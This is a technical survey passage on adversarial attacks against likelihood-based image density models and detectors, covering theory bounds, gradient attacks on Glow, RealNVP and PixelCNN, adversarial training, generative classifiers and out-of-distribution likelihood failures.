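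For a finite set of N examples, the average gives the nearest example weight 1/N, so the log-density is at most log N below the bound. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, log N is 10.8 nats. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) uses the same kind of sum of Gaussians to define a smoothed squared distance to a set. A density built on training images alone would be a poor detector, though, because with small σ it would also reject new photographs that are far from every training image.

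Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, proved a two-sided result for noisy data whose classes lie on separate manifolds. For Gaussian noise it takes a simple form. Choose a radius r, and let ω be the smallest share of the data within r of any point on M. Then there is a threshold that accepts all of M and rejects everything farther away than

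√(r² + 2σ² log(1/ω)).

If the classes are more than twice this distance apart, no connected piece of the accepted region contains two of them. For classes shaped like the unit circle, with the data spread evenly and each class considered on its own, the required gap is about 0.07 at σ = 0.01 and 0.56 at σ = 0.1. Too much smoothing can therefore join classes that are separate in the data, and an adversary can find accepted inputs between them.

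### Tweedie's formula and the size of a drop

The bound on lowering attacks comes from an identity about denoising. Suppose X is a clean data point and x is what remains visible after the noise. The best guess at X, in the sense of least squared error, is the average of all the clean points that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Tweedie's formula gives this average as

E[X | x] = x + σ² ∇log p(x).

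The score function is therefore the step from x to its best denoised version, divided by σ². In the flat example with s = 0.01, the score function at a typical point has length 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000 nats per unit of distance. At s = 0.1 the length is 10. According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported the formula in 1956. That paper uses it to correct extreme estimates, which tend to exaggerate the true values.

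Differentiating the formula once more gives the second derivatives of the log-density:

∇²log p(x) = Cov[X | x] / σ⁴ − I / σ².

*Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) traces this identity to Hatsell and Nolte (1971). The covariance describes how uncertain the clean point remains after one has seen x. Since a covariance is never negative in any direction, the log-density can't curve downwards faster than 1/σ² anywhere. It starts with a slope of at most |∇log p(x)| along any step, so for every change δ of length up to ε,

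log p(x) − log p(x + δ) ≤ ε |∇log p(x)| + ε² / 2σ².

For a Gaussian offset from a flat surface, the normal component of the score function has length |n|/s². The bound then gives exactly the earlier formula, so no general bound of this form could be tighter.

The score function's root-mean-square length over noisy data also has an upper limit, √D/σ. By Tweedie's formula, the score function at x is minus the average of the noise that could have produced x, divided by σ². The noise has a root-mean-square length of σ√D. Averaging cannot increase this length, and dividing it by σ² gives √D/σ.

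On CIFAR-10, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. At an image whose score function has length √D/σ, this attack can lower the log-likelihood by at most about 24,800 nats (11.6 bits per dimension) for σ = 0.01, and about 1,100 nats (0.5 bits per dimension) for σ = 0.1. If the density has collapsed onto the manifold, the drop has no finite bound.

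These bounds hold for the smoothed density. They apply to a trained network only as far as it matches that density, both at typical inputs and at those an adversary chooses. If the network's log-density is wrong by at most e nats at both ends of a step, the drop can exceed the bound by at most 2e. But training usually controls the average error over noisy data, and an attacked image may be one that random noise would practically never produce, so a small average error is weak evidence that the error on that image is small.

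Good samples are not proof of a close match either. Li and colleagues show that the part of the score function that points to the manifold grows like 1/σ², while the part that describes the distribution along it stays about the same size. A model can therefore generate points on the manifold even if its score function has large errors, as long as they are small compared with 1/σ². At σ = 0.01, 1/σ² is 10,000. An error of 1,000 is a tenth of that, but it would change the drop by 500 nats if it pointed the same way along a whole step of 0.5.

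### The best attack on a Gaussian model

Pope and colleagues worked out the theory for the simplest normalizing flow, which uses a linear transformation. Such a flow turns one Gaussian into another, with mean μ and covariance matrix K. The eigenvectors of K are perpendicular directions in which the data vary independently, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances in those directions. The flat surface is the special case in which k of the eigenvalues equal s² and the density along the surface is also Gaussian.

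They found the change of length ε that lowers the log-likelihood of a given input most. If the input is offset from the mean by aᵢ along eigenvector i, the best change along that eigenvector is

δᵢ = aᵢ / (cλᵢ − 1).

The constant c is at least 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest variance, and its value makes the total length equal to ε. Every component moves the input away from the mean. The denominator is small when the variance is small.

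Suppose a model has variance 1 in one tangent direction and 0.0001 in one normal direction, and an input is one standard deviation from the mean in each. With ε = 0.5, the best attack moves the input 0.5 in the normal direction and only 0.0001 in the tangent direction, even though the input starts a hundred times farther from the mean in the tangent direction.

If the input is exactly at the mean, the best attack moves it along the eigenvector with the smallest variance, which lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ_min). If all the variances are equal, the best attack moves the input directly away from the mean.

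### How far adversarial training widens the model

Adversarial training is a defence that researchers developed for classifiers. The developer attacks the training examples, trains on the results and repeats. Pope and colleagues analysed it for a Gaussian with variance σ² in all D directions. The attack pushes every point outwards, so refitting leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by 1 + α, where

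α = (2εℓ + ε²) / D,

and ℓ, which is close to √D, is the average length of a standard Gaussian vector. After m rounds, they conclude, the variance is σ²(1 + α)^m.

If training has multiplied the variance by W, their formulas for the two sides of the trade-off become

- loss on clean data: (D/2) (log W + 1/W − 1);
- average drop under attack: (2εℓ + ε²) / 2W.

The first formula has the same form as the penalty for widening in the flat example. Both are correct for any W if σ = 1, or if ε is measured in units of the original σ. The growth formula needs more care, because each round measures ε in units of the model's current standard deviation. For the variance to grow by the same factor every round, the adversary's budget has to grow with that standard deviation, and each round has to attack the examples that the previous round pushed outwards.

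With a fixed budget, accumulated attacks add the same distance ε every round, so the standard deviation grows roughly linearly instead of exponentially. In ordinary min-max training, the adversary starts from the clean examples each round. On spherical data, the best attack points away from the mean however wide the model is, so the second round produces the same attacked examples as the first. The variance therefore rises by a factor of 1 + α in the first round and then stays constant.

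The three procedures give very different results after ten rounds in ten dimensions, with a starting variance of 1 and an attack of length 1. The last two columns are in nats. The drop in log-likelihood is always for an attack of length 1, and it is 3.6 nats before training.

| Procedure | Variance after 1 round | Variance after 10 rounds | Loss on clean data | Drop under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
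| Budget grows with the model, attacks accumulate | 1.72 | 223 | 22.0 | 0.02 |
| Fixed budget, attacks accumulate | 1.72 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 0.21 |
| Fixed budget, fresh attacks on clean data | 1.72 | 1.72 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Pope and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, enough rounds make the drop smaller than any chosen value. The result requires the variance to grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to min-max training, where further rounds have no effect. A developer who wants a smaller drop has to train against a larger budget or widen the model directly.

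In the example with 100 normal directions, min-max training with ε = 0.5 would settle at s = 0.06. A typical point would then lose 49 nats under attack instead of 1,750, and clean data would lose about 130 nats on average.

Two other papers found finite widening for Gaussians with unequal variances. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, gave the adversary a price instead of a budget, deducting L/2 for each unit of squared length. In a slightly modified version of the min-max problem, a direction of variance λ ends up with variance

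λ/2 + 1/L + √(λ²/4 + λ/L).

Adversarial training adds 1/L to the model's variance in any direction where the data don't vary, and at most 2/L in any other. With 1/L = 0.01, a variance of 1 grows by 2%, while a variance of 0.0001 grows 110-fold. The increase is therefore proportionally largest in the directions with the least variance. Without adversarial training, the expected damage from an attack is infinite if the data have no variance in some direction.

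*Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2018) considers how to fit a Gaussian to fewer examples than dimensions. Ordinary maximum likelihood fails in this case because the examples have no variance in some directions, as described in the previous section. The paper's method chooses the Gaussian that does best against the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data. This means the adversary can move the examples by a root-mean-square distance of up to ρ, and can move some further than others.

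Their solution is the same formula, with L replaced by a constant γ that depends on ρ. Directions in which the data has no variance receive a variance of 1/γ, which is at least ρ²/D. In the 100 normal directions of the example, a budget of ρ = 0.5 again gives s = 0.06.

### One shift for every image

An adversary may prefer one change that works on every input, since this avoids a search for each new image. Pope and colleagues showed that the best such change for a Gaussian model is a shift of length ε along the eigenvector with the smallest variance, λ_min, which lowers the average log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ_min). They argued that adversarial training can't defend against this shift, because retraining on shifted data moves the mean by the same amount and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the adversary can use the same shift again.

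This is true only if the adversary applies the second shift to data that already carry the first. Retraining moves the model's mean to where the shift puts clean images, so shifting a clean image now raises its log-likelihood on average. To lower it, the adversary has to reverse the shift. With λ_min = 0.0001 and ε = 0.5, retraining lowers the log-likelihood of clean images by 1,250 nats on average, and the reversed shift lowers it by another 3,750. Retraining in this way fails, and more badly than the original argument implies, but only because the developer fits the model to one known shift and discards the clean data.

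The result changes if the developer keeps half the training data clean, as in the method Pope and colleagues tested on deep flows. The mean then moves only halfway, and because the clean and shifted images are ε apart, the model's variance in the attacked direction becomes λ_min + ε²/4. The original shift no longer changes the average log-likelihood, because clean and shifted images are equally far from the new mean. The reversed shift lowers it by about 4 nats.

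In a full min-max problem, the developer has to prepare for shifts in every direction and of either sign. By symmetry, moving the mean doesn't help, so the best response is to widen the model. For k equally thin normal directions, the best variance is τ² + ε²/k. In the example, this gives s = 0.051 and cuts the average drop in log-likelihood under attack from 1,250 nats to 48, but it also lowers the average log-likelihood of clean data by about 115 nats. Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar result for an adversary who can change both the mean and the covariance of the data. The best fit keeps the mean of the examples and widens the covariance.

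## Gradient attacks on trained density models

The formulas so far describe Gaussian models and smoothed densities. A trained network matches neither exactly, so finding out how far an adversary can move its log-likelihood requires experiments.

### The attack step by step

Projected gradient descent needs an original input x, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps m. Under the maximum norm, a lowering attack runs as follows:

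1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by α against the sign of its gradient, so that it goes down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative.
4. Bring any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value.
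5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until m steps are complete.

In symbols, each step replaces x⁽ᵗ⁾ with

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α sign(∇log p(x⁽ᵗ⁾))).

An attack that raises the log-likelihood changes the minus to a plus and can drop the limit ε. The gradient in step 2 is the score function, so a raising attack moves the input roughly as a denoiser would, and a lowering attack moves it in the opposite direction.

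Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because this lowers the log-likelihood more than any other change that moves each pixel value by at most a small α. mα has to be at least ε, or the attack can't use its whole budget. Models that add dequantization noise give a slightly different log-likelihood each time, so the adversary can average the gradient over several draws of the noise.

The previous section showed that the direction with the smallest variance is the weakest under a Euclidean budget. Under the maximum norm it also matters how many pixels a direction involves. Let v be a unit vector along which a Gaussian model has variance λ. If no pixel value can change by more than ε, the attack can move an image up to ε Σ|vᵢ| along v, and from the mean this lowers the log-likelihood by

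(ε Σ|vᵢ|)² / 2λ.

The sum is 1 if v involves a single pixel value and √D if it involves all of them equally. For the same variance, a faint pattern across a whole CIFAR-10 image can therefore do 3,072 times as much damage as a change to one pixel value.

### Lowering attacks on Glow and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues attacked two flows with affine coupling blocks, Glow and the older RealNVP. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, LSUN Bedroom and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). They trained Glow in three ways: on clean images (ordinary training), on attacked images only (adversarial training), and on equal numbers of both (hybrid training). Training attacks had a budget of ε = 8 and took 10 steps, while test attacks took 32 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on LSUN.

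The table gives the average bits per dimension of the attacked test images. A higher number means a lower log-likelihood, and a budget of 0 means the images were not attacked.

| Budget ε | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-10, adversarial | LSUN, ordinary | LSUN, hybrid | LSUN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
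| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 5.9 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 35.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 32 | – | – | – | 36.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

A change of one brightness level per pixel value is invisible, but it lowers the log-likelihood under the ordinary CIFAR-10 Glow model by 2.9 bits per dimension, or about 6,200 nats. With two levels the figure reaches 14 bits. A uniform distribution over all possible images would give every image 8 bits per dimension, so Glow does worse than uniform on the photographs changed by two levels.

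In any Gaussian model, doubling the attack budget ε multiplies the drop in log-likelihood by at most four. But on CIFAR-10, raising ε from 2 to 4 multiplied the drop by about 30, and raising it from 4 to 8 multiplied it by more than 6,000. A small but constant off-manifold variance can't explain this growth. The most likely cause is the affine blocks, whose scale factors can become very large on inputs unlike the training data.

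The value of 2.0 × 10⁶ is imprecise, because Pope and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images varied between evaluations once ε reached 8, with values as high as 10¹⁶. A few extreme images probably dominate the average, since one frog photograph in their paper went only from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension at the same budget. On LSUN the damage grew much more steadily, roughly doubling each time the budget doubled, up to ε = 8.

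RealNVP was also vulnerable. With ε = 8, the attack raised the CelebA model's bits per dimension from 2.9 to 14.3 after ten steps, 17.9 after twenty and 24.9 after fifty. On LSUN, the value rose from 2.7 to 10.9, 14.4 and 19.8 after the same numbers of steps. Both values were still rising at fifty steps, so the attack had not yet found the worst input within its budget, and all such results understate what an attacker could do with more steps.

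Uniform noise with the same limit per pixel value raised the figures only to 5.8 on CelebA and 4.8 on LSUN. The fifty-step attack did about eight times as much damage as the noise. An attack should do somewhat more damage than noise in any model, because it changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed. But in a Gaussian model with equal variance in every direction, set so that noise does the same damage as it did here, the best attack would do only four to five times as much damage as the noise. The larger gap fits the earlier suggestion of unusually thin directions, although a density that falls faster than a Gaussian away from the data would also produce it.

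### Raising the likelihood of noise

To raise the log-likelihood, Pope and colleagues started from images of uniformly random pixels and took 100 steps. They report that at ε = 8 the log-likelihoods were about as high as those of real images. One image they show still looked like noise after the attack but reached 4.2 bits per dimension, compared with an average of 3.4 for real CIFAR-10 images.

A counting argument suggests that this attack did nearly as well as any attack could. Consider a model that assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values. On average, it must give uniform noise at least 8 bits per dimension, so an image that reaches 4.2 has typically gained about 8,000 nats. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most 2^(bD) images can have b bits per dimension or fewer. Each of these is within 8 levels of at most 17ᴰ images, out of 2^(8D) in all. The share of noise images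 that an adversary with ε = 8 can bring down to b is therefore at most

2^((b + log₂ 17 − 8)D).

Since log₂ 17 is about 4.1, this share is practically zero for any b below 3.9, however badly the model has learned. An attack would need a budget of at least 12 levels to bring typical noise to 3.4. The argument also applies to a flow if one averages its log-density over the dequantization noise. It doesn't cover pixel values between whole numbers, where a density can have narrow spikes.

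An adversary can use both kinds of attack on the same anomaly detector. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) attacked several types of detector, making normal products look abnormal and abnormal ones look normal. On photographs of toothbrushes, changing each pixel value by less than 2/255 reduced the area under the curve to 0 for some detectors. This area is the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal item as more suspicious than a random normal one, so at 0 it ranks every normal item as more suspicious than every abnormal one.

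### What training on attacked images achieves

Adversarial training made Glow far more stable under attack, but its score on clean CIFAR-10 images worsened from 3.4 to 4.7 bits per dimension, a loss of about 2,800 nats per image. Attacks at ε = 8 raised the score to 5.8. Hybrid training did nearly as well under attack, at 5.9, and scored 3.6 on clean images, a loss of only about 430 nats. Pope and colleagues point out that the corresponding method is known to fail for classifiers.

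A density model can gain protection from attacks with little loss on clean images because it can be an equal mixture of two models, one thin and fitted to clean images, the other wide and fitted to attacked ones. The mixture's density is at least half that of either component, so the log-likelihood of clean images falls by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with the thin model alone. A single Gaussian has to become wider everywhere to get the same protection, which lowers the log-likelihood of clean images far more.

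The results look much like such a mixture. When the attack changes each pixel value by one level, the hybrid model goes from 3.6 to 4.7 bits per dimension, close to the adversarially trained model's 4.9. This is nearly half of the increase at ε = 8. A tiny change seems to take an image out of the thin component, after which the wide one keeps the log-likelihood from falling much further. Hybrid training prevents the extreme values, but an invisible change still lowers the log-likelihood by about 2,300 nats.

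Another experiment supports the idea that these models learn the attacked images themselves. Pope and colleagues generated samples from an adversarially trained Glow and evaluated them with an ordinarily trained Glow. The ordinary model gave the samples log-likelihoods about as low as those of images attacked at the strength used in adversarial training.

The main tables report tests of the defended models only against attacks that lower the log-likelihood, so they don't show whether the defence makes attacks that raise it easier. It might, because wide models need loose thresholds. The hybrid model needs a threshold of about 5.9 bits per dimension to accept the average attacked image. At that threshold, the counting argument rules out successful raising attacks on typical noise images only if the adversary can change each pixel value by at most one level. At a threshold of 4.2, it would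 rule them out for changes of up to six levels.

The tests on defended models also used the same kind of attack as the training, but with more steps. Research on classifiers had already shown that a defence can stop one kind of attack and fail completely against another.

### Fooling a classifier and a density check together

In 2017 density models looked like a promising way to protect classifiers, because adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, seemed to lie off the data manifold. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested this with a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked a separate classifier with four methods at ε = 8. The PixelCNN gave the altered images systematically lower log-likelihoods than clean ones, although it had no information about the classifier or the attacks. It also gave lower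 log-likelihoods to images with random noise of the same size, which hardly affected the classifier. The PixelCNN was thus detecting displacement in general, as one would expect of a thin model.

To turn this into a test, they ranked a new image's likelihood among those of the N training images. If T training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a very small value suggests that the image comes from a different distribution. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, but the p-values of adversarial examples clearly were not.

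PixelDefend also tries to repair the image. It goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 levels of the original. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Against the strongest attack tested at ε = 8, PixelDefend raised the accuracy of an undefended network from 0% to 46%. Combining it with adversarial training raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 32% for adversarial training alone.

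Song and colleagues gave three reasons to think PixelDefend would be hard to attack as a whole. Gradients vanished on the way back through the long repair procedure, and ten hours of computation on 100 images produced no successful attack. Gradient methods also failed to maximise the PixelCNN's likelihood. Finally, they expected the changes that fool a classifier to have little to do with those that raise a likelihood, because the two networks had been trained separately. They released their code and invited attacks.

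These came within months. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, first confirmed that a PixelCNN detects ordinary adversarial examples. Their model averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold of 4.68 rejected 1% of clean images and 99.7% of adversarial ones. They then had the attack minimise

J(x) − λ log p(x),

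where J(x) is the classifier's output for the true class minus its highest output for any other class. J is negative once the classifier is wrong, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to likelihood. With the same threshold, the detector now caught 0% of the adversarial examples. The PixelCNN even rated them as more likely than the originals.

The flat model of the previous section helps to explain how an image can become more likely while it fools a classifier. A typical real image is a distance s√k from the surface, and moving it straight to the surface raises its log-likelihood by k/2 nats, or about 1,500 nats for CIFAR-10. The gap between the average image and the threshold adds another 3,500. The change that fools the classifier can therefore lower the log-likelihood by about 5,000 nats before the image reaches the threshold. Song and colleagues had themselves noticed that the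 PixelCNN was good at detecting changes that lowered the likelihood, but not those that raised it.

Uesato and colleagues also broke the repair procedure. They found that gradient methods could maximise the likelihood after all if the model described each pixel with a continuous distribution instead of 256 separate probabilities. To avoid the vanishing gradients, they used SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs alone. It makes two copies of the image, adds a random pattern of small positive and negative changes to one, subtracts the same pattern from the other, and compares the outputs. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient. The attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 10%, compared with 75% under the best earlier attack.

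*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced accuracy to 9% with a different attack, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness. *AdvFlow* (2020) used a density model in the attack itself. It shaped its changes to images with a normalizing flow trained on clean images, and detectors flagged these changes less often than those from a comparable attack without a flow.

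### Generative classifiers

One weakness of PixelDefend was that it used separate networks for the density model and the classifier. A generative classifier uses class densities p(x|y) to choose the label, so the same model can label an image and judge whether it is normal. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) built such classifiers from variational autoencoders to test the "off-manifold conjecture" that adversarial examples are far from the data manifold. Its detectors reject an image if p(x) or the joint density of the image and its predicted label is too low, or if the class probabilities look unusual. Each threshold is set to reject 5% of clean images.

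The first results supported the conjecture. On MNIST, the density checks caught every image from attacks that reduced a generative classifier's accuracy to zero. Generative classifiers were also generally more robust than comparable networks that predict labels directly. Vanishing gradients did not seem to be the reason, because SPSA did worse than the ordinary gradient attack. In tests on distinguishing CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from frogs, with changes of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy stayed above 95% under SPSA but fell to 67–84% under the gradient attack.

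In these tests the adversary didn't know about the detector, but an appendix describes an attack on both the classifier and the detector. On MNIST, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found that putting more weight on evading detection made the attack worse at fooling the classifier, and they concluded that it couldn't break both together. But against the most robust classifier, the share of images that got past both rose from about 6% with no weight on detection to about 22% with a weight of 1. With no weight, the attack fooled the classifier on 64.5% of images, and the detector caught 90.7% of these. With a weight of 1, it fooled the classifier on only 28.8%, but the detector caught just 22.4% of these.

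On images of aeroplanes and frogs, with changes of up to 0.1, the combined attack fooled two of the classifiers roughly 40% and 70% of the time, and the detector caught very few of the altered images. Changing the weight on detection from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suspect that the attack kept finding the same "hole" near the model's manifold, and that this manifold approximates the data's manifold poorly. They attribute the poor approximation to the decoder, which measures errors pixel by pixel. So a model's density can be low off its own manifold and still not reveal inputs that are off the data's manifold.

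Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that even a nearly perfect generative classifier is not guaranteed to be robust to attack. Their counterexample, with specific numbers, has two classes in 1,000 dimensions. 99.9% of class 0 lies in a shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, and the rest is spread through the ball inside it. Class 1 lies between radius 2 and radius 3, except for one part in a million, which is also in the inner ball. A point in that ball therefore belongs to class 0 with a probability of 99.9%.

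Suppose the model describes class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. This is almost right, because only about 10⁻⁴¹ of that ball's volume is inside radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model is less than 0.1 nats in either direction. But the model gives class 0 so little density inside radius 1 that it assigns every point there to class 1 with near certainty. An adversary can therefore move almost any example of class 0 inwards by at most 0.1 and change the model's answer without changing the true class. The move also raises the log-likelihood by about 80 nats, so no threshold would catch it.

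The failure arises because errors in regions where data are rare barely affect an average measure of fit, and in high dimensions most of the data can be close to such a region. A thin model isn't the cause, since both classes fill a volume here.

Fetaya and colleagues trained flows based on Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class. Maximum likelihood training does little to make such a model learn the classes, because knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to can raise its log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the log-likelihood itself runs to thousands. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.8% without an extra reward for correct labels and 84% with one. The same imbalance hampers detection, because a lead of only 14 nats over every other class gives a label a probability of 99.999%. An image can therefore have almost the same joint density with the wrong label as with the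 right one.

Two attacks had to fool both the classifier and a likelihood threshold. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools both, succeeded on only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image, staying where the model gives the wrong label for the target and the threshold accepts the input. It succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images within a Euclidean distance of 33/255, or about 0.6 brightness levels per pixel value. The threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of clean test images. The boundary attack never succeeded on MNIST.

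The difference comes from the likelihood of images that lie between classes. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. For MNIST, the log-likelihood fell steeply between the two images, and only 0.5% of pairs had a path that stayed above the threshold. For CIFAR-10, every blend was above the threshold, and blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs. The boundary attack on CIFAR-10 could therefore move from one class to another without crossing a region of low density. When the researchers put CIFAR-10 photographs behind MNIST digits, the model still recognised 98% of the digits but gave blends high likelihoods, as on CIFAR-10. The high likelihoods were therefore due to the complexity of the images, not to difficulty in telling the classes apart.

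The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found gradient attacks on generative classifiers easy to detect in at least some settings, and Fetaya and colleagues note that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma didn't try the boundary attack. The off-manifold conjecture describes attacks well when they aren't constrained to stay near the data, but it fails as a defence because an adversary who knows about the density check can search for an adversarial input that passes it.

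### Diffusion and flow-matching models

The image models in these experiments are now several generations old. Diffusion models have replaced them in many uses, as have flow-matching models, which learn a velocity at every point and follow it from noise to data. There appears to be no published attack from 2025 or 2026 that directly optimises the likelihood of either kind of model. Computing time can't fully explain this, because at the speed Guth and colleagues reported for a standard diffusion network, a hundred gradient steps on one image should take around a minute.

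Some attacks resemble attacks on the log-likelihood but have other aims. People who want to stop others from training an image generator on their photographs can add small changes that spoil the training. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) describes a standard way to find these changes by maximising the model's denoising error while limiting the size of the changes. With suitable weights, the sum of these errors over all noise levels gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so this method resembles an attack that lowers the likelihood. However, it may lower only the bound, and it is meant to ruin the images the model later generates, not to mislead a detector. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on robots that choose their movements by flow matching. The attack places a patch in the robot's view to disturb the learned velocity at the first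 of ten steps, and it does not use the likelihood.

There is more evidence on diffusion models, the successors to PixelDefend, and it follows the same course. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount how the estimated accuracy of one well-known defence on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 70.64% in the original paper to about 46% under stronger gradient attacks, then to 16.8% when evaluators fixed the defence's random numbers. Liu and Wei also found that the defence typically moved attacked images further from the originals, from a Euclidean distance of about 1.1 to 3.6. But with the random numbers fixed, it shrank a cluster of slightly different images from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24, mostly by compressing differences off the manifold. This compression provided the real protection, and the rest of the apparent protection came from the difficulty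 of finding a good gradient through random noise.

Researchers have also returned to generative classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites several that use diffusion models, along with reports that they are robust to attack. Fetaya and colleagues' result is a reason to test these classifiers with more than one kind of attack. Other researchers have stopped relying on likelihoods. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) examine batches of images instead of single ones, comparing how widely a classifier's internal features spread in clean and suspect batches. With changes of 4/255, they could detect adversarial images with near certainty from a batch of ten.

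Developers continue to build detectors on the likelihoods of the new models. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) fit a diffusion model to the internal features of an image classifier instead of to pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) takes a similar approach and computes the likelihood with the probability flow ODE. An adversary can also attack the network that produces the features by looking for an image whose features seem ordinary.

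*FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow-matching model to protect energy-sector intrusion detection systems from adversaries who try to copy them by sending many artificial queries. It flags queries whose likelihood is below the range of legitimate ones. To evade it, an adversary would need to raise the queries' likelihood while keeping them useful for copying the system.

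## Why models give high likelihood to inputs unlike their training data

An adversary often doesn't need to search for an unfamiliar input with a high log-likelihood, because whole datasets of ordinary images already score higher than the images the model was trained on.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.39, so the log-likelihood of an SVHN image was about 2,300 nats higher on average. Images of a single colour had 0.59 bits per dimension, which made their log-likelihood about 6,100 nats higher than that of CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN and a VAE also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Similarly, a Glow trained on FashionMNIST,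 which contains small pictures of clothing, gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood (1.83 bits per dimension) than clothing (2.96).

The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 higher likelihood. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping early wouldn't have helped either, because the model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN higher likelihood throughout training.

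### The variance explanation and a test of it

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause by approximating the log-density to second order around the mean image. If two datasets have the same mean, the approximate lead of the new dataset over the training data is

½ Tr[H (Σ_new − Σ_train)].

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the mean, the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so a dataset with less variance scores higher. For a version of Glow that changes volume by the same factor at every input, they reduced the lead to a positive constant times

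12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃².

The α's depend on the network's weights. The numbers are how much CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the image. No choice of weights makes the expression negative. They describe SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. As a check, they reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

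Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this explanation by adding slight Gaussian noise to SVHN. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the noise raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. If pixel variance were the cause, SVHN should have kept its lead. Instead, the noisy house numbers scored lower than CIFAR-10. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the reported shift fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 brightness levels.)

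Lu and colleagues conclude that the second-order approximation is too coarse. Their test refutes the version that counts only the variance of pixel values. It is weaker evidence against the general formula, because H can differ greatly between directions, and variance matters most in the directions where the density is narrowest.

A Gaussian model of two neighbouring pixels can give a simpler dataset higher likelihood than its own training data. The pixels can be described by their sum and difference, scaled to be perpendicular directions of unit length. In this example, the training data have a standard deviation of 1 along the sum and 0.1 along the difference. Under a Gaussian fitted to these data, their average log-likelihood is 1 nat below the value at the mean. For a simpler dataset with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.05, the average is only 0.53 nats below that value.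 Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel of the simpler dataset raises its total variance from 0.81 to 0.83, still well below the training data's 1.01. But its average log-likelihood falls to 1.04 nats below the value at the mean, which is lower than the training data's average.

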